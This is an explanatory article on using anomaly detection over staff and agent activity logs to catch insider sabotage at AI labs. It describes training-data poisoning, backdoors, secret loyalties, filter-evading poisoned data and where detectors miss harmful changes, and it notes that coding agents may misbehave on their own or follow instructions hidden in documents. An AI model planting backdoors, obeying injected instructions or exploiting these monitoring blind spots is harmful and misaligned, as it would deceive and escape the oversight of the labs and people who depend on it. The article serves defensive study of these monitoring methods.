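# AI-based anomaly detection on staff file and system activity as a defence against insider sabotage at AI labs

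## Insider sabotage at an AI lab and the proposal to watch for it

Insider sabotage at an AI lab occurs when someone authorised to use the lab's systems deliberately damages or secretly alters its models, data, code or experiments. The insider might be a junior engineer, a contractor or the chief executive. A lab here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains its own large AI models. One proposed defence is to record in detail what staff do on the lab's systems and use software, increasingly AI, to flag unusual behaviour.

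An insider at an AI lab could in principle interfere with a model's training data, its training code, its weights, or the smaller experiments that researchers use to decide what to train next. The weights are the very long list of numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files. Training adjusts them little by little over weeks or months, using data and code that many employees work on. The training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume after a crash.

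### Sabotage and theft

Most public worry about insiders at AI labs concerns theft, as do the best-known recent prosecutions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from November 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee that January in a case about thousands of stolen pages on Google's AI technology. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That charge remains an allegation, and neither case involves damage to a model.

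Stealing a model's weights leaves different traces from sabotaging the model. A thief has to copy the weights somewhere else, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. (Stealing documents or ideas can involve far less data.) Sabotage need not move anything out of the lab, and the change itself may be tiny. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. The report puts those documents at about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments in which labs measure text. It estimates that a frontier model of five trillion weights would train on about 100 trillion tokens, so the same documents would make up about three parts in a billion. The experiment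 did not test models near that size, so applying its result to them is extrapolation. Even at 13 billion weights, though, the malicious documents were tiny compared with a copy of the model.

Timing also differs, and in this respect sabotage is easier to defend against than theft. Once a copy of the weights has left the lab, the harm is mostly done, and an alarm the next morning comes too late. A sabotaged model is still in the lab, and if the lab discovers the tampering before releasing the model or building the next one on it, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only time and money. So a slow detector that would be nearly useless against theft could still be worth having against sabotage.

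### What sabotage could do to a model

Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks by their effect on the model. They use "model sabotage" only for making a model worse, and "model subversion" for making it serve the attacker's ends, which includes backdoors and secret loyalties. Here, "sabotage" covers both, because a system that monitors staff would have to catch either, and the record of a changed file looks much the same whatever the purpose of the change.

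Degradation is the easiest kind of sabotage to picture. A model might come out of months of training noticeably worse at mathematics than it should be, with the team unable to work out why. Sabotage can also disrupt the training itself. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a team's training jobs. Banerjee and Aarne consider degradation of the model fairly easy to spot, since labs constantly test performance and log a measure of error alongside each checkpoint, which makes a sudden drop stand out. Their argument is convincing for a sudden drop but less so for a training run that someone has held back from the beginning, because the lab has no untampered version to compare it with and disappointing runs are a normal part of research. Their report does not cover slowing a lab down through bugs in its training infrastructure, although they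 call this "quite plausible".

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for everyone but leave small security holes when it detects a government project. Testers who never supply the trigger would see nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are already feasible. They also describe a milder kind of subversion, a general political slant, which they think evaluators can find by asking a model enough political questions, because the slant doesn't depend on a trigger.

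A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger either, but it would choose when to act. If thousands of officials relied on it for advice, it could tilt that advice towards the interests of one executive at the company that trained it whenever it could do so unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne call this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to do this, but expected that this might change soon. In their account, a secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and the attacker may do technically the same thing in both cases. For a defence based on monitoring staff, this means that as models improve, the same act by an insider could have much worse consequences while leaving exactly the same entry in the records.

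Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than nation-states, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They also list grievance and ideology as motives, but doubt that money is much of one, since stealing weights or ordinary cybercrime would pay better than sabotage. These are judgements, not based on a count of incidents. Banerjee and Aarne single out two groups of insiders. Junior researchers and engineers have access to the training data and the weights without attracting much notice. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, which raises an awkward question about whom a monitoring team reports to.

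Some attacks on models need no insider. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 got a backdoor into DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, through text he had posted on public websites. Monitoring DeepSeek's staff would not have detected this attack.

### The proposal to watch for it

Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model's behaviour from outside is unlikely to uncover a backdoor or a secret loyalty. They think analysing the weights directly works better, but it is expensive for a frontier model, and an attacker may have designed the backdoor to survive it. If a lab cannot rule out sabotage by examining the model, a trustworthy record of who did what during its development becomes more valuable. Their recommendations include logs that nobody can alter undetected and stronger programmes against insider threats.

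Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has made the fullest public commitment of this kind in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it publishes and revises. One goal is to move towards an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. The company wants to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, which for Anthropic include AI systems as well as people. Its reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, and providing assurance that nobody has manipulated the training of its models.

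The target date is January 1, 2027. The edition of the roadmap online in June 2026 gave the same date and worded the goal the same way, and Anthropic changed neither when it revised the roadmap on October 19. The October edition opens with twelve dated updates on various goals, some completed and one retired, but none about "eyes on everything". As of that revision, the goal was still open, with no public report of progress. The lack of an update is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic tends to post one when a goal changes or ends, and a project can be well advanced without one. In December, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. "Monitoring" there could mean watching models or watching staff.

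Anthropic probably chose the date because of its forecasts. It thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have reached the "eyes on everything" state by then. It redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its protections to attackers, but gives every full-time employee the full text. Most of the people the monitoring would cover can therefore read whatever the full roadmap contains about it.

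AI labs limit some staff access to important systems, but restrictions slow research, and the labs grew out of an academic culture in which people talk openly about their work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the main one does not contain model weights. Monitoring appeals to such a company because it leaves access unchanged. That also makes it a weaker protection than restricting access, since it prevents nothing by itself and depends on somebody noticing in time and acting.

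### Fixed rules and anomaly detectors

Software can search activity records using fixed rules, anomaly detection, or both. A fixed rule is a condition written in advance that applies to everyone, such as "alert on any bulk copy of weight files". An anomaly detector uses a baseline, which is a model of what is normal for a given person, role or team. It gives each new stretch of activity an anomaly score, which measures how far the activity departs from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

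Suppose an engineer copies checkpoints between data centres every night as part of her job, and a policy analyst one day opens a single weight file. A rule that flags bulk copying produces an alert about the engineer every night until someone tires of the alerts and exempts her, after which the rule no longer covers her. It never flags the analyst, because he opened only one file. An anomaly detector gives the engineer's copying a low score because it is part of her baseline. It gives the analyst's access a high score because he has never opened such a file before, though he may have a good reason to.

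A researcher who edits the code for preparing training data on most working days could make one of those edits malicious. The bulk-copy rule would not apply, and the edit would be typical of the researcher. The harm would lie in the edit's content, which neither the rule nor a comparison with past habits examines. Sabotage by people who work on what they sabotage will often look like this, and detecting it is the central difficulty for the approach.

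Rules work well for actions that no honest employee ever has reason to take. For example, a finished checkpoint should never change. A lab can compute a checksum from it, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and alert on any mismatch. Banerjee and Aarne favour checks of this kind against an attacker who swaps a model's weights for a doctored set. They add that the same check is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed value to compare them with. Most work at a lab also involves frequent changes made for good reasons, so a rule against change is no use there. The case for anomaly detection rests on the need to monitor this work.

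Another advantage of rules is that people can understand them. An employee can know the rule beforehand, and an investigator can say exactly what set off the alert, whereas a high anomaly score may mean only that someone's activity that day was unusual for them. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, and the public record of sabotage at AI labs is thin, so the people writing rules have few examples to work from. Rules also go stale as work changes, a problem Anthropic evidently had in mind in February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of its old roadmap entries, lists candidate security research projects from that month. One was to build behavioural models that would flag anomalous user activity and adapt as the company's ways of working changed. By early April the company had begun work on two projects, but not this one. It may have pursued the idea elsewhere,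 but in early 2026 it was evidently treating adaptive anomaly detection as a research question.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Any detector misses some malicious activity and flags some innocent activity. Most detectors score one user-day at a time, meaning one person's activity on one day. Here are invented results for a test on 1,000 user-days, of which 20 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
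|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user-days | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent user-days | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 15 out of 64, or about 23%, so an investigator who checked every alert would find an innocent explanation for roughly three in four.

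A 5% false-positive rate means that the detector flags 5% of the 980 innocent user-days, not that 95% of its alerts are right. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all scored activity that is malicious. The base rate in the table is 2%, surely far higher than at any real lab, and the same detector would have lower precision at a lower base rate. Moving the threshold does not solve this problem, because lowering it flags more innocent days as well as more malicious ones, and raising it flags fewer of both.

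Counting user-days rather than people also changes what recall means. If the 20 malicious user-days belong to 20 different people who each acted once, a recall of 75% misses five of them. If one person acted on all 20 days, the same detector flags that person 15 times, and the lab needs to take only one of those alerts seriously.

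## What a lab can record, and what traces sabotage leaves

A detector can score a user's activity on a given day only from what the lab's systems recorded. Most of these records are activity logs, which list what an account did, such as opening a file, running a job or changing code. A typical entry contains the time, the account, the machine, the action and the object of the action, but almost never the reason for it. AI labs publish little about their logs, but they use much the same kinds of systems as other software companies, and what those systems record is well known.

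### The sources of records

Security software on a staff laptop records each program that starts and the account that started it, and often the files it opened, the network addresses it contacted and any USB drives plugged in. It normally doesn't record the files' contents. At an AI lab it also misses most of the work, because researchers use their laptops mainly to control machines in a data centre. The laptop's log may show a single nine-hour connection and nothing of what the researcher did on the remote machine.

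Staff reach those machines through an identity system, which checks who they are and grants access. Each entry in its log records the account, the time, the device, the network address, the service requested and whether the login succeeded. Investigators depend on these entries to link activity in the other logs to a person, but the entries identify only an account. They look the same if a colleague uses an unlocked laptop or a program uses the account's credentials. They also don't record what the account did after logging in.

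Datasets, results and weights are kept in a file store, whose log can record the account, the file, the operation (read, write or delete) and the number of bytes. A write entry shows that a file changed, but finding out what changed requires a copy of the earlier version. Logging every access is expensive because a training job may read millions of files, and the large cloud providers leave this logging off by default. Read entries matter most for detecting theft, but detecting sabotage depends more on write entries and on old versions of files, which cost far more to keep than the log does.

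A code repository records each saved change, or commit, with the exact lines that somebody added and removed, a name, a time and a short explanation. At most software companies a second person reviews a change before it joins the main code, and the system keeps the reviewer's name, any comments and the results of automated tests. It doesn't record how closely the reviewer read the change, and it doesn't contain code that nobody committed. The missing code is a real gap in research, where people often run experiments from a private copy with half-finished edits.

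The training-job scheduler decides which jobs run on which processors. For each job, it records the account that submitted it, the command and settings, the start and end times, and how the job ended, including any account that cancelled it. It records little of what the program did while running. Jobs often run under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The file store then lists the service account as the writer of everything the job produced, and only the scheduler's record links those files to an employee.

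Data pipelines collect raw text, filter it, remove duplicates and mix the result into training data. The record of one run might list the inputs, the outputs, the code version and the number of documents before and after processing. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to log every filter and modification, so that if poisoned data is found later, investigators can work out which step let it in. They also want labs to record the source address and collection time for public data, and which model wrote any model-generated text. None of these records show whether the text is harmful. If a run discards 4.1% of its documents instead of the usual 4.0%, the counts don't show whether it discarded the right ones.

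For each saved copy of the weights, a checkpoint store can record the training step, the time, the account that wrote it, a checksum and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It does not record how the weights got their values. Banerjee and Aarne discuss recording much more at every step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. One copy of a model with five trillion weights takes up ten terabytes, so saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes. They also point out that training is not deterministic, so repeating a run need not give the same weights. An auditor who reran the training and got a different model could not conclude that somebody had tampered with the first one. When a model goes into use, they want simpler records of who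 approved it, what tests it went through and how it is supposed to behave.

Internal chat often contains the reasons missing from other records. A chat system stores the sender, channel, time and text, and a message asking someone to clear out old checkpoints can explain a burst of deletions that would otherwise look alarming. It doesn't capture what people say in person or on their own phones. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal documents to measure how much of its research AI now does, so at least one lab already treats chat as data about how its staff work. Internal AI tools can also log each request and response, and any commands the AI runs. Chat and AI tool logs are the most personal records on the list, and the law limits what an employer may collect from them.

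Anthropic's roadmap calls for centralised records, and an invented case shows why separate ones are not enough. A checkpoint changes at 2:14 in the morning. The file store records that a service account made the change. The scheduler shows that a job under that account came from an engineer on the evaluation team. The repository holds the code that the job ran, which one colleague wrote and another approved. The identity system shows that the engineer logged in at six the previous evening from her usual laptop, and the log of the company's AI tools shows that a program she had left running overnight submitted the job. An investigator with only the file store would know just the time of the change and the service account that made it. To trace the change through all these systems, the lab needs synchronised clocks, account names that match across systems, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

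### Matching acts to traces

The table lists the main forms of sabotage, the record most likely to show each, and what an investigator would still need to find out.

| Act | Record that would show it | How the entry looks | What else one would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting another team's finished checkpoint | File store, checkpoint store | Unusual, since finished checkpoints rarely change | Whether a repair or a move between stores explains it |
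| Altering the weights of a run one works on | Checkpoint store, scheduler | Routine, since weights change at every step | Whether the data and settings account for the new weights |
| Replacing the weights that a product uses | Deployment log, checksum of the running model | Routine during a release, unusual at other times | Whether the weights match an approved checkpoint |
| Cancelling a colleague's job | Scheduler | Unusual for most staff, routine for administrators | Whether the colleague asked, or an urgent job needed the processors |
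| Changing shared software so that colleagues' jobs fail | Code repository, scheduler | Routine, since shared software changes and jobs crash all the time | Whether the failures began with the change |
| Editing training data outside one's own work | File store, data pipeline | Unusual | Whether the person was helping out or changing teams |
| Editing training data that one prepares | Data pipeline | Routine | What the new text would teach the model |
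| Making a subtly wrong change to code or settings | Code repository, review record | Routine | What the change does in training, and whether the error was honest |
| Deleting data, code or checkpoints | File store, code repository | Routine for old files, unusual in bulk or for files in use | Whether anyone still needed them, and whether a copy exists |

How unusual a log entry looks depends mostly on whether the person normally works on the thing they damaged, and has little to do with how much damage they did. Someone who knows the lab's routines could tell from the entry alone that writing to another team's checkpoint is odd, whatever the new file contains. A harmful change to one's own code is recorded as a routine event, because the harm is only in the content of the change.

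Suppose an engineer rewrites the part of the training code that handles very long documents, and the new code silently drops the end of each one. The finished model will be somewhat worse with long texts. The record shows forty changed lines, one approval and a full set of passed tests. It would show the same whether the engineer had dropped the text deliberately, dropped it by mistake, or written correct code. A second engineer who read the forty lines carefully might find the fault, but that wouldn't prove sabotage, since honest engineers make such mistakes too.

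Ownership is an imperfect guide even to which events are unusual. Researchers work with files they don't own when they change teams, help each other with failed runs or clean up after people who have left. A senior engineer responsible for shared systems may have legitimate reason to touch nearly everything, so very little would be unusual for that account. Staff constantly delete old checkpoints because they take up a great deal of space, but deleting the only recent checkpoint of a run still in progress would be strange for anyone.

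### Harm in the content

Reading a file's content to detect sabotage works better for code than for training data. Labs first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, then post-train it on smaller datasets that shape how it behaves. Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders can poison pre-training data by putting text online, but that most post-training data is private, so tampering with it generally takes inside access. They think labs probably also check post-training data less thoroughly. The need for inside access partly helps a system that monitors staff, because an insider has to change the data through some account.

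Even if a log captures the change, a reader may not recognise it as harmful. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to identify the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. They also describe "inductive backdoors", where a model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from data that contains neither. In a separate essay, Banerjee recounts an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model prompted to favour owls generated sequences of plain numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers showed the same preference. The effect appears only when both models come from the same base model. A complete log of such a dataset would not show a reader what was wrong with it, because any visible sign of harm would appear only in the trained model.

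Poisoned text is also hard to spot because training datasets are so large. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from the training data of a five-trillion-weight model. Since one poisoned token in a thousand would get through, they estimate that an attacker who needed 287,000 to survive would have to submit 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The filter does force the attacker to submit a thousand times more text, which helps any detector that watches for large additions. But the estimate is again an extrapolation, and it treats the filter's accuracy as fixed, although an insider may know how the filter works. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that someone could replace the filter or quietly make it less accurate. The insider's activity would then appear as a routine code change, while the harmful text arrived from elsewhere.

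Some tampering with a model's weights leaves traces. Setting many weights to zero is easy to see, and adding random noise to them makes the loss jump. Neither trace shows who was responsible, and researchers sometimes set weights to zero for good reasons, such as making a model cheaper to run. Banerjee also thinks labs are less likely to notice tampering than the joint report suggests. He thinks developers may be moving so fast that they skip these checks even though they have the data. He adds that an attack could make a model worse in real use without lowering its test scores, and that when a score does fall, the cause may be hard to find.

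That last difficulty is a good reason to keep detailed records even where no detector could have raised an alarm at the time. If a model turns out to be bad at long documents, engineers can list every change to the relevant code since the last good version and read them with a specific fault in mind. This is much easier than spotting the bad change among thousands on the day somebody made it. Banerjee suggests a similar check for backdoors. If a lab could guarantee that nobody had altered its stored training data since training, it could run all of it through the finished model and look for misbehaviour, which might expose the trigger as well as the backdoor. He concedes that this would take a lot of computing power, that the guarantee is hard to achieve, and that the lab might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The check would also be of little use against an inductive backdoor,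 whose trigger need not be in the data.

### Coding agents under staff accounts

Coding agents weaken the assumption that an entry under an employee's account records something the employee did. These AI systems take a task from a person and then edit files, run commands and start jobs by themselves, for minutes or for many hours. If an agent works with the employee's credentials, the file store, the repository and the scheduler all record its actions under the employee's account.

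In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how many AI agents it runs. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint gives the same number, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000". The count is Anthropic's own and covers only that platform, so the company-wide number may be higher. If 3,000 employees (an invented figure) had started those agents, each would have had ten running at any one time, on average.

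According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion decisions by agents that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made over a thousand a day. Each decision may not produce exactly one log entry, but the volume is clearly far more than people generate by hand, and nearly all staff would look abnormal against a baseline from before the agents arrived. Time of day is also a much weaker signal. Activity at three in the morning used to suggest that a person was doing something unusual, but now it may only mean that an agent is still working.

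The hardest problem is working out who acted. When a harmful change appears under an engineer's account, the engineer may have typed it or asked an agent for it. The agent may also have misunderstood a harmless request, misbehaved on its own, or followed instructions hidden in a document it was reading. The lab would want to respond differently in each case, for example by dismissing a person or fixing a tool. Mint reports that AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In such work, the employee may contribute only a sentence or two to the record. A suspected employee can also say that the agent made the change, and this will often be true.

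A lab can reduce the confusion by giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person who started it. It can also keep the agent's transcript, the full record of its instructions, its actions and its explanations of them. The transcript may give an investigator evidence of purpose that a hand edit doesn't leave, because a person has to tell an agent what to do. It is less useful when the instruction looks as ordinary as the change the agent made.

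Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's AI agents before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. These figures don't show how closely the company monitors what employees do by hand. They also don't show how many of the blocked or flagged actions began with a bad instruction from a person, which is the number that would matter most for insider sabotage.

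Agents also add to the load on code review, which is often the only time a second person looks at the content of a change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. As their queue grows, reviewers have less time for each change, but the recorded approval looks the same however little time they had.

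## How a detector learns normal behaviour and scores departures from it

A detector turns log entries into a short list of people or events for an investigator to check. It groups the entries by person and period, describes each group with numbers or as a sequence, compares the description with a baseline, and computes an anomaly score. Some of the choices that matter most for catching sabotage come before any machine learning.

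### From log entries to features

Since each system has its own log format, the software must first translate the entries into one vocabulary. *Log2Sig* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) maps login, web and file records onto a common list of behaviour types. For each user and day, it then produces the ordered sequence of actions and a count of each type. At an AI lab, the counts, or features, for one engineer's Tuesday might be 210 files read, six jobs started, four checkpoints written and none deleted.

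A count of checkpoints written would be the same for an engineer who saved four from her own run and one who overwrote four belonging to another team. To tell them apart, a lab would have to add a feature such as the number of writes to files that the person's team doesn't own. It could not simply borrow its features from published research, because much of that research uses CERT, a set of simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University. CERT contains logins, emails, web visits, file operations and USB connections, but no training jobs or checkpoints.

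The length of the period over which activity is scored also matters. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) scores sessions, roughly the time between logging in and logging out, because a total over a longer period can hide a small change. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of the same name that Google has used since 2018. It scores single events, then combines each person's events over seven days, because most attacks consist of several mildly suspicious acts rather than one glaring one. At a lab where coding agents keep working after their owners have gone home, a session has no clear end, so fixed periods are probably the safer choice.

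### Distance from an average

The simplest baseline is an average. For each feature, the detector stores the person's mean over recent weeks and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number usually varies from day to day. The score is the distance between the day's value, x, and the mean, counted in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose an engineer writes four checkpoints a day on average, with a standard deviation of two, and one day writes 14. Her score is z = (14 − 4) / 2 = 5. If her daily counts followed a bell curve, a score that high would turn up by chance about once in 3.5 million days, but extreme days are much more common in real work. She may have joined a new project that saves its state more often, and she would then keep scoring high until the baseline adjusts. She would also score 5 if she had written her usual four checkpoints and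 overwritten ten good ones with damaged ones.

Comparing her with her colleagues can settle some of these cases. If the other people on the new project write 12 checkpoints a day on average, with a standard deviation of four, her score against them is only 0.5. A peer baseline also works for a new employee, who has no history. But it tends to flag anyone whose job is unlike everyone else's, which may be most people in a small research team.

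The formula fails for actions a person has never taken. If an engineer has deleted no checkpoints in six months, her standard deviation for deletions is zero, and scoring her first deletion would mean dividing by zero. *Wavelet-Aware Anomaly Detection in Multi-Channel User Logs* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each count with a baseline for the whole population and adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which keeps the result finite. But the score for a person's first deletion would then depend mostly on the chosen constant. This is a problem for detecting sabotage, because a first-ever deletion or a first write to another team's files may be the only visible sign.

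### Choosing the peer group

The official organisation chart is a poor guide to who works with whom. Google's system counts people as peers if they attend meetings together, review each other's code, report to the same manager or share a cost centre. A meeting of three counts for more than a meeting of thirty, and sharing a manager counts for twice as much as sharing only a manager's manager. The system ignores meetings marked as private. It refreshes this data daily, so a person's baseline starts to change when they change teams.

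These peer groups require every account to belong to a person with colleagues. Kantchelian and colleagues say their method does not apply to service accounts or AI agents, and they leave open how to describe such accounts. An AI lab that gives each coding agent its own identity, as good record-keeping requires, would need to compare the agent's activity with something else, perhaps the tasks that other staff give their agents.

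### Isolation forests

An average treats each feature separately, so it can miss an odd combination of ordinary values. For example, reading 300 files and starting no jobs are each normal for some people, but the combination might be rare. An isolation forest can pick up such combinations, and it can be trained without examples of misconduct.

*RIFT* (2026) describes the standard version. The software builds a tree from a random sample of, say, 256 user-days. It picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample, and splits the user-days into those above it and those below. It keeps splitting each group the same way until every user-day is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. It then builds many more trees from other random samples.

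Unusual days end up alone after fewer splits. Suppose that on 255 of the days someone read between 20 and 60 files, and on the remaining day someone read 900. A random cut between 20 and 900 has a 95% chance of falling in the gap above 60, which isolates that day at once. The usual score is:

s = 2^(−h/c), where c = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h is the average number of splits it took to isolate the day, n is the sample size, and H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k. The term c is the number of splits an average point would need, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A day that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76.

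*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combines both kinds of method. It tracks each person's usual rates with a moving average and trains one isolation forest for each role. The framework lets the forest's output raise a borderline score but gives it little weight. This caution seems sensible, because a forest can show that a day was easy to isolate but give an investigator little idea why.

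### Reconstruction, with a detailed case

An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If its makers train it only on normal activity, it learns the regularities of that activity, for example that people who start many jobs also read many result files. It rebuilds a day that breaks those regularities badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the real features and the rebuilt ones:

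error = (1/k) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where k is the number of features, xᵢ is the real value of feature i and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one.

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin apply the same idea with a transformer encoder. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can relate each part of the input to every other part. They train the encoder on a CERT release that simulates 1,000 employees over 501 days. For each session they compute 35 features, most of them counts of events such as file or email actions. They allow for nine sessions a day, so one person's record contains 501 × 9 × 35, or 157,815, numbers, many of them padding.

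The network has about 5.4 million adjustable parameters. It processes one person's whole record at a time, and training reduces its average squared error in reconstructing the records of employees who did nothing wrong. It then reconstructs each new record and passes the errors to a second detector. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin try an isolation forest, the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point has fewer close neighbours than the points around it do, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal points and flags whatever falls outside. They prefer these to a cut-off based on the mean error because a few extreme values can distort the mean.

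The design flagged almost every malicious user in simulation, but it would be harder to use at an AI lab. Each test case covers one person's record of up to 501 days rather than a single day, so an investigator would still have to find out what triggered an alert. The method also requires training data free of misconduct. The researchers knew which simulated employees to leave out, but a lab that suspects sabotage wouldn't know whom to exclude.

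### Predicting the next event

A sequence model keeps the order of events, which counts discard. Given what a person has done so far, it assigns a probability p to each possible next event. The score for the event that actually happens is −ln p. An event with a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, writes each user-day as text and uses a language model for the prediction. The day's score is then the average over its T scored pieces of text:

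score = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(piece, given everything before it)

The text includes a profile of the employee, with fields for organisational role and personality. When Angdembay swapped in another simulated employee's profile and left the activity unchanged, the model predicted that activity less well. The detector's baseline for normal behaviour therefore depends partly on who the person is. This can be legitimate, since deleting a checkpoint is more suspicious for a lawyer than for a storage administrator, but a high score may reflect the person's profile rather than anything they did.

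*Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that hides one action at a time and predicts it from the actions before and after. Because it needs the later actions, the model can only work after the fact, which is acceptable for sabotage that takes weeks to do harm. The model reduces each action to one of 192 codes, which combine eight types of action with the 24 hours of the day. Two file writes in the same hour of the day therefore have the same code, whichever files they changed. Additional features record details such as the type of file and whether the person used their own computer, but not whose file it was.

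### Linking people to files

In one common graph design, each user, machine and file is a point in a network, and each access is a link between two points, so the graph records what was accessed as well as who accessed it. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) applies this design to cloud access logs. Its model summarises each point by what it connects to, then estimates how strongly any two points should be linked. The anomaly score is the gap between the estimated link and the observed one. If the model estimates a link of 0.02 between a policy analyst and a store of model weights, and the analyst opens a file there, the observed link is 1 and the score is 0.98. In the graph that Yumlembam and colleagues use, the points are instead individual actions, linked when they follow one another or are of similar types.

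Google's system also scores how well a person and a resource match. It represents the resource by the people who have used it before, and the person by their role and peers. To train it without examples of attacks, the designers made artificial ones by shuffling real events. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a payroll table, the artificial events pair Alice with the payroll table and Bob with the chip design. A neural network learns to place real pairs close together and artificial pairs far apart, and the distance between person and resource is the anomaly score.

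Some artificial pairs will look perfectly normal, for instance when Alice and Bob do the same job. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, such mistakes don't matter in the long run, because the trained model ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action, given the person's circumstances) / P(action)

A lower lift means a more suspicious event. Suppose a file receives one in 10,000 of all accesses at a company. If it receives one in 100 of the accesses by people in circumstances similar to Alice's, the lift is 100, and her opening it is unremarkable. For someone in a group where the figure is one in a million, the lift is 0.01. Rarity alone doesn't raise the score, so people aren't flagged merely for working on obscure things.

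The same logic gives a low score to an engineer who damages the pipeline she maintains, as Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge in more general terms. The design also has gaps that matter more for sabotage than for the theft of secrets. It ignores the content of a resource and the kind of access, so it treats viewing a document and changing it alike. It also drops any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day, because such resources are considered uninteresting for security, and at a large lab these could include the shared training code.

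To reduce false alarms from innocent new projects, the system removes events from the list when several people in similar positions do similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that corrupting several employees is much harder than corrupting one. A lab could clear our engineer this way if her teammates' checkpoint counts had jumped in the same week.

### How ordinary features dilute a telling one

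A detector with many features has to combine them into one score. Fisher's method is a standard way to do so. It starts from a p-value for each feature, which is the share of normal days that would look at least as unusual on that feature. Suppose that on one day an engineer's writes to other teams' files have a p-value of 0.01, her login times 0.2 and her number of emails 0.5. If the features are independent, Fisher's statistic is:

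X = −2 × (ln 0.01 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.5) = 13.8

With three features, chance alone would produce a value at least this large on about 3.2% of normal days. On a normal day at a lab with 3,000 staff, about 95 people would look at least as unusual as the engineer. The number would have been 30 with the first feature alone, and it roughly tripled because the lab added two features on which she looked ordinary.

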